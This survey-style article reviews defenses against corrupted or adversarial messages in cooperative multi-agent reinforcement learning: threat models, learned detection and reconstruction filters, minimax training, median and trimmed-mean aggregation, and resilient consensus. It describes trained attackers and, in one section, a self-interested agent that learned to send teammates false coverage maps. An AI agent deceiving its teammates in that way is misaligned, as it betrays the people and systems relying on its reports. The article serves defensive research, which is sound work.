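# Defenses against corrupted messages in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

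## Agents that act on messages, and how the messages are corrupted

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several software agents or robots to pursue a shared goal. Each agent usually observes only part of its surroundings, so the agents send each other messages and learn to act on the ones they receive. Messages help the team perform better but also make it easier to mislead, because someone who alters a few of them can steer an agent whose own sensors work perfectly. A message is corrupted if an attack or a fault makes it differ from what an honest, working sender would have sent. Some defenses repair suspect messages or give them less influence. Others combine all the messages so that a few false ones cannot dominate, hold a vote over different subsets of the messages, or train the agents on altered messages in advance. Most defenses protect the receiver of a message rather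 than the sender.

### Nine agents looking for food

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) tests a defense in FoodCollector, a small simulated game. Nine agents of different colors move around a flat field, each looking for food of its own color. The field has a round obstacle in the middle and poison scattered around it. Each agent has six short-range sensors and detects nothing beyond their range. When a red agent finds blue food, it sends the blue agent a message of eight numbers, which give the red agent's location and the distance to the food measured by its sensors. Each agent stores the eight most recent messages from its teammates.

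An agent loses half a point on every step while it still has food to find, and another point whenever it touches poison. The game stops after 200 steps, so an agent that never finds its food ends at −100 or lower, while one that finishes around step 40 loses about 20 points.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from such rewards by trial and error. It learns a policy, a rule (here a neural network) that turns the agent's information into an action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less because the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The blue agent cannot sense all the food in the field, a limitation called partial observability. *When to Communicate* (2026) attributes the value of messages to this limitation, because agents that observe different parts of the environment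 hold different beliefs about it, and each can resolve some of the others' uncertainty.

The standard formal model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of

- a set of N agents and a set of possible states s of the environment;
- for each agent, a set of actions and a set of observations, with a function that determines what the agent observes in each state;
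- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the current state and the joint action a of all the agents;
- a reward function R(s, a) and the discount factor γ.

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a problem that is cooperative because all agents share the reward, and decentralized because each acts on its local view. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with messages, in which each agent i has an action policy p(aᵢ | τᵢ, mᵢ) and a separate message policy. τᵢ is the agent's own history of observations and actions, and mᵢ is whatever the communication protocol delivers to it. An attack on communication changes mᵢ but does not affect the agent's sensors. In the FoodCollector environment, the agents' movements do not affect one another and messages are the only link between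 them, so the effect of such an attack is unusually easy to isolate.

### The path of one message

*Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) describes the path from observation to action with three functions. The sender j encodes its observation into a message, mⱼ = enc(oⱼ), and sends it over the channel. The receiver i aggregates its own observation with all the messages that reach it, fᵢ = agg(oᵢ, {mⱼ}). A policy function then picks the action from the result, pol(fᵢ).

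In FoodCollector, the encoder is a fixed rule, and aggregation places the lists end to end. The 93 numbers from the agent's own observation and 64 from its teammates enter one small network, which picks one of eight directions or no move. About two fifths of the policy's input therefore comes from teammates. In many other systems, the encoder is a trained network, the messages are vectors that no person can read, and the receiver takes a weighted sum of them. The channel can also fail without an attacker. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) models this with a variable for each link between two agents, equal to 1 when the link works and 0 when it loses information.

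A designer can put a defense at any stage of this path. Training can change the encoder and the receiver's policy together. On the channel, cryptographic signatures can show who sent a message and that nobody altered it in transit. Xue and colleagues place a learned filter just before aggregation to pick out suspect messages and reconstruct them. The aggregation step can use a median instead of a sum. It can also multiply each message by a reliability weight between 0 and 1, as *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) does. The receiver can work out an action from each of many small selections of messages and take the most common action, which is the idea behind the ablated message ensemble of Sun and colleagues.

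A receiver can check a message against its own experience and against the other messages. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a message announces a target at coordinates (1,1), but the receiver has already searched there and found nothing. Comparing messages can also help, because honest senders who observe the same world tend to send messages that imply similar decisions. This helps less when agents are searching for food and only one teammate has come near it, because no other message supports the one useful message, and it can look just like a false one.

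### Threat models

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do. Proofs and test results hold only under the threat model used to obtain them, and published threat models differ in important ways.

| Work | Messages corrupted | Size of change | Point of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | At most C of the N−1 that one receiver gets | Unbounded | Channel or sender |
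| Yu and colleagues | Each one with probability p | Unbounded | Channel |
| Xue and colleagues | Those from malicious agents | Penalized as it grows | Sender |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Those from F unknown agents out of N | Depends on the attacker's type | Sender |

Sun and colleagues limit the number of corrupted messages to C < (N−1)/2, so honest messages always form a majority. With nine agents, the attacker can change at most three of eight messages. They argue that the attacker needs resources to take over each channel or agent, and that hardware faults usually affect only a fraction of the team. Yu and colleagues set no such limit. If the attacker changes each message independently with probability p = 0.3, it changes 2.4 of the eight on average, but four or more on about 19 percent of steps. A guarantee that needs an honest majority does not apply on those steps. Good results under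 one of these models therefore do not carry over to the other without further argument.

The size of the change matters as much. Under bounded corruption, each message may change only slightly. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, for instance, cap the straight-line distance between the original vector and the altered one. Under unbounded corruption, a false message may be anything. Sun and colleagues object to the bounded model because it excludes many realistic attacks, such as swapping a word in a sentence, which can reverse the meaning and still read naturally even though the numerical change is large. Unbounded corruption can also be inconspicuous. A false FoodCollector message still consists of eight numbers between −1 and 1, so it will pass a format check.

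Encryption and signatures help a good deal against an attacker who tampers with the channel, but not against a compromised sender, which encrypts and signs its false messages like any others. In the model of Xue and colleagues, a malicious agent alters only its messages and otherwise acts like a good teammate. Its teammates do not know which agent is malicious and cannot tell from its actions. Xue and colleagues also assume that malicious agents do not coordinate, while Sun and colleagues allow them to. Coordination matters for any defense that relies on agreement, because three false messages that support each other are far more persuasive than three random ones.

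Standen and colleagues also distinguish altering messages that agents sent from injecting new ones, and corrupting what one receiver gets from corrupting what a sender broadcasts to everyone. Sun and colleagues treat broken sensors and failed links as no worse than attacks. This is right for a worst-case guarantee as long as the faults stay within the limit C, which interference that hits every link at once would exceed.

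### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the policies it attacks, and a black-box attacker does not. Xue and colleagues assume a black-box attacker because they consider the white-box one too idealized for many real situations, while Standen and colleagues assume full knowledge in order to find the worst case. For judging a defense, though, the more useful question is whether the attacker knows about the defense. Mitchell and colleagues sort corrupted senders into four types on roughly this basis:

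- *Faulty*: the sender is broken, and its messages serve no goal.
- *Naive*: someone has optimized the messages to mislead the team, without knowing that any detection mechanism exists.
- *Cautious*: the attacker suspects that there is some detection mechanism but knows no details, and so keeps its messages within the range of normal ones.
- *Omniscient*: the attacker knows the defense exactly and optimizes directly against it. This is what later work usually calls an adaptive attacker.

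They tried the types on a team of six agents. Each agent saw a 9-by-9-pixel patch of a small photograph and used the others' messages to help decide whether the photograph showed an airplane or a car. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5. One very crude defense they tried ignored any message whose numbers were too large overall.

| Accuracy | No attacker | Faulty | Naive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
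| No filter | 0.750 | 0.742 | 0.502 | 0.549 |
| Size filter | 0.720 | 0.714 | 0.723 | 0.563 |

The size filter raises accuracy from chance almost to the level of a healthy team when the attacker is naive. It is close to useless against the cautious attacker, which only has to avoid large numbers, and it gave that attacker's messages full weight. The faulty sender is not a useful test of the filter, because it barely hurts the team even without one. A better filter, which checked whether each message was plausible by itself, also did much worse against a stronger attacker, with an accuracy of 0.733 against the naive attacker and 0.540 against an omniscient one. (The filter that Mitchell and colleagues propose, which checks messages against each other, held up better.) Testing a defense only on faulty and naive senders therefore shows only that it stops attackers who don't try to get past it.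 Xue and colleagues make the same point about their own filter, which can quickly become less effective once attackers know about it and adjust.

A filter that passes all honest messages cannot catch every false one, because a capable omniscient attacker can make its messages as similar to honest ones as it needs to. But the closer the attacker stays to honest messages, the less harm it can do. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose judging a filter by the damage from the strongest attack that gets past it, rather than by the share of false messages it detects.

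### Measuring the damage

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) gave an early demonstration that adversarial messages can arise in a learned team without an outside attacker or any reward for harming the others. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they trained six agents to cover a grid world together, then replaced one with an agent rewarded only for its own coverage and let it learn while the other five stayed fixed. Decoding the messages back into maps showed that the cooperative agents reported their coverage accurately, while the self-interested agent had learned to send false maps of the ground it had covered. Its return was 103.7, against 45.5 for a self-interested agent that could not send messages. The effect disappeared when the agents were not competing for the same ground. The cooperative agents largely recovered, to a return of 60.8,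 once they could train further alongside the self-interested agent.

The same experiment provides the three quantities for judging any defense. Clean performance is how well the team does when no message is corrupted, which here was an average return of 67.1. Attacked performance is how well it does when messages are corrupted in a specified way, and the cooperative agents' return fell to 45.6. The no-communication baseline is how well agents do if they ignore all messages, which here was 63.2. If attacked performance is below this baseline, the team would have done better without communication.

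The gap between clean performance and the no-message baseline measures the benefit of communication. If a defense lowers an unattacked team's performance by more than this gap, the team would do better without messages. In the coverage task the gap is only 3.9, less than the spread between episodes. In a path-planning task with sixteen agents, Blumenkamp and Prorok measured a performance of 29.1 with honest messages and 22.4 without any, and a single self-interested sender reduced the cooperative agents' performance to 8.9. The baseline should come from agents trained without messages, as it does here and in FoodCollector. A team trained to rely on messages and then muted would probably do worse, which would make any defense compared with it look better than it is.

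Attacked performance needs more care because it depends so much on the attack. Standen and colleagues attacked one team in a simulated road network, where up to 20 vehicles lose points mainly for collisions. The team's clean return was −28.2, and its return under attack ranged from −28.5 to −261.1, depending on the method and on how often the attacker struck. One method changed the receiver's action on every step it attacked but lowered the team's return by only about one point, so a count of changed actions can badly overstate the harm. A team that chose its messages from a small learned vocabulary, instead of sharing raw observations, never fell below −32.8 on the same roads. In a simple navigation game, some attacks raised the team's return from 1.56 to as much as 2.04, presumably because the agents had not learned to play it well. An attacked score close to the clean one is therefore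 evidence for a defense only if the same attack seriously harms the same team without that defense.

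## Detecting corrupted messages and reconstructing them

A receiver that suspects a message can discard it, but then loses whatever the sender knew. Xue and colleagues try to recover the original instead. Just before aggregation, their filter replaces each suspect message with an estimate of what the sender would honestly have sent. The filter works well against the attacker it trained on, but much less well against one that retrains afterwards. Some messages also can't be rebuilt by any method.

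### Training an attacker first

The filter needs false messages to learn from, so Xue and colleagues begin by training an attacker. They take a team that already cooperates well and hand one randomly chosen agent over to the attacker. A small neural network reads that agent's history, its incoming messages and the message m it was about to send. The network outputs the mean of a normal distribution, and the attacker draws a vector δ from that distribution. It then either adds δ to the message or blends the two:

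m′ = m + δ  or  m′ = (1 − ω)m + ωδ

The attacker learns with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Its reward is the negative of the team's reward. A penalty of 0.001 times the squared distance between m and m′ discourages large changes.

### Two networks and three training signals

The filter consists of two networks, a detector h and a reconstructor g. At each time step:

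1. The detector reads each message by itself and outputs the probability that it needs repair.
2. The filter flags each message at random with that probability.
3. The reconstructor takes each flagged message, again by itself, and outputs a replacement.
4. The protocol aggregates the replacements with the unflagged messages and delivers the result as usual.

Training maximizes a sum of three terms, where m is the original message, m′ is the one that arrives, and y is the true label (malicious or honest):

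J = J_PPO(h) + β₁ E[y · log h(m′)] − β₂ E[(m − g(m′))²]

The first term rewards the detector when its choices of which messages to flag raise the team's return under attack. Return alone gives little guidance in a large space of possible messages, so the second term pushes the detector's probabilities toward the true labels. The third term moves the reconstructor's output closer to the original message. Xue and colleagues set both weights, β₁ and β₂, to 0.001.

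They also train the reconstructor to return honest messages unchanged, so an honest message that the detector flags by mistake should come out much as it went in. However, the reconstructor learns only from the third term, so it is trained only to produce messages numerically close to the originals. Two equally close replacements can still lead the receiver to different actions.

The second and third terms require the true label and the original message. Both are available in simulation, because the people training the filter also run the attacker. Once deployed, the filter needs neither to run, but it cannot learn from a new attack unless someone finds out which messages were false and what they should have been.

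### Results against a fixed attacker

In the first test, a predator-prey game, three predators chased six prey on a 7-by-7 grid, and each predator saw only the 3-by-3 patch around it. A catch required two predators to act at once and earned the team 10 points. In a harder version, the team lost half a point for a failed attempt. The predators communicated with CommNet, which gives each agent the average of all the messages from the previous step.

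Before training, the attacker in effect added random noise, which hardly hurt the team's performance. After training, it cut the team's return by 40 percent in the easier version and 33 percent in the harder one. Xue and colleagues then froze the attacker and trained the filter against it, which brought the return back toward that of an unattacked team.

The second test used TarMAC, in which receivers learn how much attention to give each message. The agents were cars that had to cross road junctions without colliding, with at most five cars on the easy map and 20 on the hard one.

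| Success rate (%) | No attack | Attack | Attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy map | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 87.2 ± 4.7 | 96.4 ± 1.4 |
| Hard map | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 88.8 ± 7.3 | 93.2 ± 8.1 |

On both maps, the filter recovered nearly three quarters of the lost success rate. The result on the hard map is weak evidence, because the 95 percent interval of ±8.1 points is wider than the whole loss of about six points.

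The third test used NDQ, a method that learns to minimize communication, in two small StarCraft II battles. In one, three exploding units called Banelings must strike together to kill an enemy that a medical unit keeps healing. In the other, an Overseer must find four enemy units and report their positions to two Roaches, the team's fighters. Win rates fell steeply under attack, then rose to about 60 and 55 percent with the filter. Xue and colleagues examined one step in detail and found that the attack had changed a Baneling's preferred action and the filter had changed it back.

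They also enlarged both StarCraft teams to four agents and made two of them malicious. The filter still restored coordination, although it needed many more training steps. Two of the three messages each honest agent received came from attackers, but the filter doesn't need an honest majority because it judges each message separately. The two attackers did not coordinate with each other, however.

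Xue and colleagues also disabled one stage at a time in two further experiments. When a random message generator replaced the reconstructor, the team could hardly recover. Performance was also poor when the filter repaired a randomly chosen agent's message instead of using the detector. Both stages therefore contribute, but the first experiment is a weak test of reconstruction, since inserting random messages may itself do harm. Deleting the flagged messages would have been a better comparison, because it would show how much reconstruction adds to detection. They also give no baseline without communication, so it is unclear whether the filtered teams did better than agents that ignore messages.

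### Retraining the attacker

Xue and colleagues then froze the trained filter and let the attacker in predator-prey learn again. The team's return fell by about 30 percent in the easier version and 20 percent in the harder one, bringing back much of the original damage. The NDQ teams showed the same pattern.

Their reply is R-MACRL, which treats attack and defense as a zero-sum game: whatever return the team gains, the attacker loses. The defender looks for the filter with the best worst case,

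max over filters ζ, min over attackers ξ, of E[Σ γᵗ rₜ | ξ, ζ].

A single filter is often a poor answer, because an attacker can learn its particular weakness. A random mix of filters can do better, as a small example with invented returns shows:

| Team return | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 40 | 28 |
| Filter B | 30 | 38 |

A team that always uses filter A gets 28 in the worst case, and one that always uses filter B gets 30. If a team uses A 40 percent of the time and B 60 percent, it gets 34 on average against either attack. The attacker's best mix is to use each attack half the time, which also gives the team 34 on average. Neither side can gain by changing only its own mix, so the two mixes form a Nash equilibrium.

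R-MACRL builds up such a table using policy-space response oracles. It starts with a few attackers and filters, plays them against each other to fill in the table, and computes the equilibrium mixes. It then trains a new attacker against the current mix of filters and a new filter against the current mix of attackers. Both join the table, and the process repeats until training produces nothing new or reaches the round limit. PPO finds the new attackers and may miss a stronger one, so the final mix has no certificate.

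The next table compares the resulting defender with a single filter trained in the ordinary way. The values are expected team returns, so higher is better.

| Team and task | Single filter | R-MACRL |
|---|---|---|
| CommNet, no penalty | 40.74 ± 0.23 | 41.75 ± 0.00 |
| CommNet, penalty | 31.91 ± 0.94 | 35.38 ± 1.28 |
| TarMAC, easy map | −4.24 ± 0.08 | −4.08 ± 0.04 |
| TarMAC, hard map | −9.80 ± 0.08 | −9.33 ± 0.29 |
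| NDQ, Banelings | 11.32 ± 0.15 | 12.36 ± 0.26 |
| NDQ, Overseer | 16.33 ± 0.54 | 17.70 ± 0.16 |

R-MACRL does better every time, by roughly 2 to 11 percent. These gains are modest for a method that must train a population of attackers and filters. With two attackers in predator-prey, the gains are smaller (41.64 against 41.25, and 36.83 against 35.27), and the intervals overlap.

The table also probably doesn't measure the worst case. A retrained attacker had cut the single filter's return by about 30 percent in the easier predator-prey game, yet in this table the single filter is only 2.5 percent behind R-MACRL. Either R-MACRL is nearly as easy to exploit as the single filter or, more likely, the attackers used for this comparison were weaker than the retrained one. Xue and colleagues do not report training a new attacker against the finished mix of filters, which would be the decisive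 test. Sun and colleagues point out that learned filters of this kind have no guarantee against adaptive attackers.

### When a message can be rebuilt

Yu and colleagues scale down unreliable messages instead of repairing them, and consider repair "not quite practical". A useful message contains something the receiver does not already know, so if an attacker replaces it entirely, there may be nothing left from which to rebuild the original.

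The third training term shows how far this objection reaches. The reconstructor that minimizes the average squared error is

g*(m′) = E[m | m′],

the average of all the originals that could lie behind the message that arrived. If the attacker adds only a small δ, those originals are all similar and their average is a good estimate. If the attacker sends something unrelated to m, the best the reconstructor can do is output the average message.

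Suppose the Overseer reports that the enemy is in one of four corners, (±1, ±1), each equally likely, and the attacker replaces the report with noise. The reconstruction with the smallest expected error is (0, 0), the middle of the map, but the enemy is never there. The Roaches would do better to ignore the reconstruction and search. More training data or a larger network would not help, because only the Overseer knew the enemy's position.

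A related problem arises when a false message is identical to an honest one. The reconstructor should change "(1, 1)" if the attacker sends it when the enemy is at (−1, −1), but keep it if the Overseer sends it honestly. A network that receives only this message as input cannot do both.

The filter still helped in the Overseer battle, most likely because the attacker there altered one message instead of erasing it. The attacker used a fixed, learned rule that took the original message as an input, and the reconstructor could learn to undo that rule. This would also explain why retraining the attacker did so much damage, because the reconstructor would then have to undo a new rule. Xue and colleagues also chose the malicious agent at random, so it may not always have been the Overseer.

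Repair can also use redundant information from another source, such as a second teammate's report of the same enemy. Xue and colleagues' filter cannot do this because it processes each message separately and does not use the receiver's own observations. A reconstructor that processed all the messages together could repair more, but several coordinated attackers could then mislead it.

### Recovering a message from the past

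Several systems from 2026 use past messages as another source of redundancy. *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss* (Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues, 2026) addresses lost messages. A recurrent network, which keeps a running memory of earlier steps, predicts how each teammate's observation will change. When a message is missing, the receiver acts on the prediction.

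Kafadar and colleagues also address the weakness of training the predictor only for numerical closeness. They multiply the prediction error at each step by max(0, 1 + λÂ), scaled so that the weights average 1. Â is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the chosen action was than the policy's average, and λ is 1 in their tests. Training therefore gives the most weight to errors at steps where the team is playing well.

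In the HearSee task, one agent sees the target but not its own position, while the other sees both agents' positions but not the target. The return was −24.3 with all messages, −26.3 when only one in five got through, and −37.5 when none did. Without the weighting, the return was −35.9 with one in five messages and −102.6 with none. Prediction helped less with four agents that each saw only one coordinate axis. Their return with no messages was −1,133.6 with the weighting and −1,264.4 without it, both far below the −834.4 they achieved with full communication.

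In another task, only a stationary speaker sees the target, yet without the weighting the listener did about as well when it received every message (−27.2) as when it received none (−27.0). It could hardly have done so without ever learning where the target was, so the predictor presumably starts from a shared observation and remembers the target, which does not move. If so, the result doesn't contradict the argument about the Overseer, because it shows that a receiver can keep using old information, not that it can recover information it never had.

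*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* applies recurrent prediction on a larger scale. In this 2026 study, teams of 40 to 100 simulated robots lost messages with a probability of 0.2 and had no collisions. A separate safety filter corrected up to 8 percent of the robots' movements, so prediction was not the only reason for the lack of collisions.

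Lost messages are an easier problem than corrupted ones, because the receiver knows which messages are missing and needs no detector. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers both detection and reconstruction, but for electricity meter readings instead of messages between teammates. Its system protects a model that forecasts demand. Six specialist networks each examine a different kind of evidence about a series of readings, and a coordinator accepts or rejects the series. Like the filter of Xue and colleagues, the system uses true labels only during training.

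When the detector rejects a series, the system finds a similar clean stretch from the same customer's past and uses it to decide how strongly to smooth the suspect readings. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of attacks it catches, was above 0.91 on every combination of dataset and attack. Repair reduced the error in the input by up to 83 percent. The two stages together took 7.95 milliseconds on average, within a 16-millisecond limit for control messages. This approach suits electricity use because it repeats from day to day and the operator has a trusted record of it, whereas a robot exploring an unfamiliar building has no such record.

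*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) describes the same two stages in teams of language-model agents. A detector flags a response, and a second module discards or rewrites it.

### Building redundancy into the message

Song, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, argue that defenses that find and counter malicious messages usually add communication stages and overhead. Their method instead builds redundancy into the message itself. Each object, attribute and value gets its own long random vector, and the sender combines these vectors by fixed algebraic rules. Long random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular to one another, so moderate noise rarely makes one resemble another.

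In one version of Hallway, a simple coordination task, the new method's success rate fell only from 100 to 92.7 percent under the strongest single-step attack. The rate for CroMAC, an earlier robust method with ordinary neural messages, fell from 99.3 percent to zero. The new method's advantage was much smaller on a StarCraft map, where its success rate fell from 67.2 to 18.6 percent and CroMAC's fell from 16.3 to 0.5 percent.

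These attacks can change each message only by a limited amount. A compromised sender has no such limit and can encode a false position as cleanly as a true one. The extra redundancy then helps the false position arrive intact.

### Finding the compromised agent

Repair also depends on the detector, and detection is hard even with extensive internal information. In *BARD-MARL*, Murimi (2026) tried to identify compromised agents in groups of 25 and 100 simulated traffic lights that had learned to communicate. The detector combined each light's pattern of behavior with signals from inside the communication network. Murimi scored it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen compromised agent looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, which would be 0.5 if the detector were guessing.

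The best AUC was 0.982, on the larger grid, when a tenth of the lights were stuck on one signal phase or were coordinating on the same one. The average over all attacks was 0.727 on the larger grid and 0.581 on the smaller one. The detector could barely pick out compromised lights that inverted their queue readings among 100 lights, with an average AUC of 0.571. It also used the true share of compromised agents to decide how many to flag, and that information would not be available in a deployed system.

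Murimi then cut the communication links to the flagged lights. This did not reliably improve traffic, and under one random-noise attack it made traffic significantly worse. Cutting off an honest light by mistake removes useful information. The same mistake does much less harm with a reconstructor that leaves honest messages nearly unchanged.

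## Combining messages with medians and trimmed means

A receiver doesn't need to identify false messages if it combines all the messages using a rule that a few senders cannot dominate. Statisticians have long used such rules to protect estimates from faulty measurements. The rules work well when every message estimates the same quantity, but much less well when each teammate reports something different.

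### Eight position reports

Suppose eight teammates report how far along a road an object is, in meters:

4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 4.1, 4.0, 100, 100

The last two reports are false. The mean is about 28.1, far from every report. Changing one of n reports by x moves the mean by x/n, so if corruption is unbounded, a single sender can move the mean anywhere. The median, here the midpoint of the two middle values, is 4.15. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of values at each end and averages the rest. Dropping two at each end gives 4.175.

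If the sixth report also becomes 100, the trimmed mean rises to 28.15, because it drops only two of the three false values. The median moves only to 4.25. If the fifth report also becomes 100, the median rises to 52.15. A rule's breakdown point is the smallest share of inputs that an attacker must control to push the output arbitrarily far. It is 1/8 for the mean of eight reports, 3/8 for this trimmed mean and 4/8 for the median.

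| Rule | Output for messages m₁, …, mₙ | Corrupted inputs tolerated | With n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σ mⱼ | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | Sort the values, drop b at each end, average the other n − 2b | b | 2 if b = 2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | The median of each coordinate separately | ⌈n/2⌉ − 1 | 3 |
| Geometric median | The point v that minimizes Σ ‖v − mⱼ‖ | ⌈n/2⌉ − 1 | 3 |

The last two rules extend the median to vectors. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages.

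For single numbers, the median and the trimmed mean stay between the smallest and largest honest reports as long as the attacker stays within these limits, but the attacker can still influence where in that range the output falls. If the two false reports had been −100 instead of 100, the median would have been 4.05 instead of 4.15. That difference is harmless here because the honest reports span only 0.3 meters, but the attacker could have moved the output much further if they had spanned 30 meters. How well these rules protect a receiver therefore depends on how closely the honest senders agree.

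### From numbers to learned messages

*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) studied medians in a setting where honest senders do agree. Many workers train one neural network together, and each sends a server a gradient, a vector of proposed changes to the network's parameters. In distributed computing, "Byzantine" describes faults or attacks that can replace a message with anything. Xie and colleagues proved that both kinds of median keep training moving in the right direction when up to ⌈n/2⌉ − 1 of the n gradients are corrupted. The coordinate-wise median also works if the attacker corrupts different workers in different coordinates, as long as fewer than half the values in each coordinate are false.

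The proofs assume that honest gradients are independent samples from one distribution centered on the true gradient, and that their noise is limited. With 20 workers, 6 of them corrupted, the typical error of an honest gradient must be at least 3.7 times smaller than the true gradient for the coordinate-wise median, and 13 times smaller for the geometric median. The geometric median nevertheless did slightly better in an experiment with the same numbers of honest and corrupted workers, where the attacker sent large random vectors. Training with the geometric median went as if there had been no attack, while the coordinate-wise median slowed it a little.

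Messages between teammates rarely meet these assumptions. Honest agents in different places see different things, so their messages differ even without corruption. Each number in a list of positions also has its own meaning, but a trained encoder can spread one fact over many coordinates. Training could equally well have produced the same code with its axes rotated. The geometric median would rotate with the messages, but the coordinate-wise median could keep different information.

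The coordinate-wise median of several honest messages can be a message that no agent sent. For example, the median of (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) is (0,0,0), which loses the nonzero entry of each message. Their geometric median is (⅓,⅓,⅓), the same as their mean. The ablated message ensemble of Sun and colleagues avoids this problem by taking the median over actions instead of messages.

Information that only one teammate has is harder to preserve. Suppose that seven teammates have found no food and send 0, while the eighth has found some and sends 1. The median is 0, so the information about the food is lost. Any rule whose output is guaranteed to stay within the range of the honest messages, even when one message is false, must also output 0 here, because the 1 might be the false message. To use the eighth message, the receiver needs some other reason to believe it.

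### A median in a trained team

Mitchell and colleagues tested a coordinate-wise median on a team of six agents that had to cover the free cells of a 24-by-24 grid as quickly as possible. Agents exchanged messages with teammates within 16 cells. Each receiver normally applied a learned transformation to its neighbors' messages and added up the results. After the team had finished training, they replaced this sum with the median.

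The main measurement, shown in the table, was the percentage of the area covered by step 58, when six perfect agents would just have covered everything. The last column gives the results when one of the six agents was self-interested and had learned to send misleading messages.

| Aggregation | Whole team, no attacker | Per cooperative agent, no attacker | Per cooperative agent, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
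| Sum | 71.9 | 12.0 | 5.8 |
| Median | 50.9 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| No messages | 45.9 | 7.6 | not tested |

The median stopped the attack, even though the attacker had trained against it. The cooperative agents covered almost exactly as much ground with the attacker present as without it. But with no attacker, the team using the median reached only 71 percent of the normal team's coverage and kept about a fifth of the benefit of communicating. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the median filters out most cooperative messages along with the adversarial ones. The median only slowed the agents, which by step 345 had covered as much ground with it as with the normal rule.

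This probably overstates how much a median hurts performance. The network had learned to interpret sums, and a median of several vectors usually has a different size from their sum, so part of the loss may come from the mismatch. A team trained with the median from the start could learn to send messages whose information is kept when the median is taken, for instance by having neighbors repeat each other's discoveries. Mitchell and colleagues did not train such a team. The no-message figure, though, seems to come from turning off messages in a team trained to use them, so it is probably too low as a baseline. A simple random walk that preferred cells not yet covered reached 44.7 percent without any messages.

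### When the messages are learning parameters

Medians and trimming are better suited to the messages agents exchange in fully decentralized training, where no central computer collects everyone's experience. Each agent observes the full state and the joint action but only its own reward, and the goal is to maximize the team's average reward. So each agent keeps a critic, a model that predicts the team's future return from the current state. It regularly sends the critic's parameters to its neighbors and averages the parameters it receives with its own, which gradually spreads information about everyone's rewards. The trained policies need only the state, so an attack on these messages does its damage during training.

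All the critics estimate the same function, so honest messages should end up similar. Plain averaging is still fragile, because the agents repeat it thousands of times. Suppose three honest agents hold the value 4, a fourth always sends 100, and everyone averages all four. Ignoring what the honest agents learn in the meantime, their value is 28 after one round and about 95 after ten. The false value doesn't have to be extreme, since the honest agents' values will converge to any constant the fourth agent keeps sending. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that a single agent of this kind can make all the others learn policies that serve its own objective.

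Trimming each parameter separately, by dropping the H largest and H smallest values, where H is the assumed maximum number of corrupted agents, can still produce a bad estimate. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in state 0, and of −3, −2 and −1 in state 1. They fit the average reward with a line that should have intercept 2 and slope −4. A corrupted agent always sends intercept 5 and slope −10. After trimming, the honest agents' estimate for state 0 still ends up above 3, the highest reward any of them receives there.

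This happens because trimming also removes honest values. While the false intercept is the highest, each agent drops it along with the lowest honest intercept, which raises the average. The false slope is the lowest, so the agents drop it along with the highest honest slope, which lowers the average. These two errors partly cancel in state 1, so data from that state do little to correct them.

Figura and colleagues instead reduce each received vector to one number before trimming. With a linear critic, V(s) = φ(s)ᵀv, where φ(s) is a fixed list of features of the state and v holds the parameters. One learning step can move v only along φ(s), so the only thing agent i needs from neighbor j is how far j moved:

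εᵢⱼ = φᵀ(ṽⱼ − vᵢ) / (α‖φ‖²)

Here ṽⱼ is the vector that j sent, vᵢ is the receiver's own vector before its update, and α is the step size. The result approximates j's prediction error, and it is exact once the two agents' parameters agree. Agent i then

1. drops the H largest of the values above its own (or all of them, if there are fewer);
2. drops the H smallest of the values below its own in the same way;
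3. averages the rest, including its own value, and moves v along φ by that average times α.

If H = 1 and an agent whose own error is 0.5 receives 0.3, 0.6 and 9, it drops 0.3 and 9 and uses 0.55, the mean of 0.5 and 0.6. A corrupted agent can still send a whole vector of false parameters, but only one number derived from that vector can affect the update.

### What trimming can guarantee

Trimming can also make two groups of agents discard each other's values as extreme, in which case the groups may never agree. Figura and colleagues therefore require a (2H+1)-robust network. This means that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with 2H+1 or more neighbors outside its own group. That agent drops at most 2H values, so it always keeps at least one from outside its group. The condition is demanding even when every agent can communicate with every other.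 If nine such agents split into groups of four and five, none has more than five neighbors outside its group, so the proof covers at most two corrupted agents.

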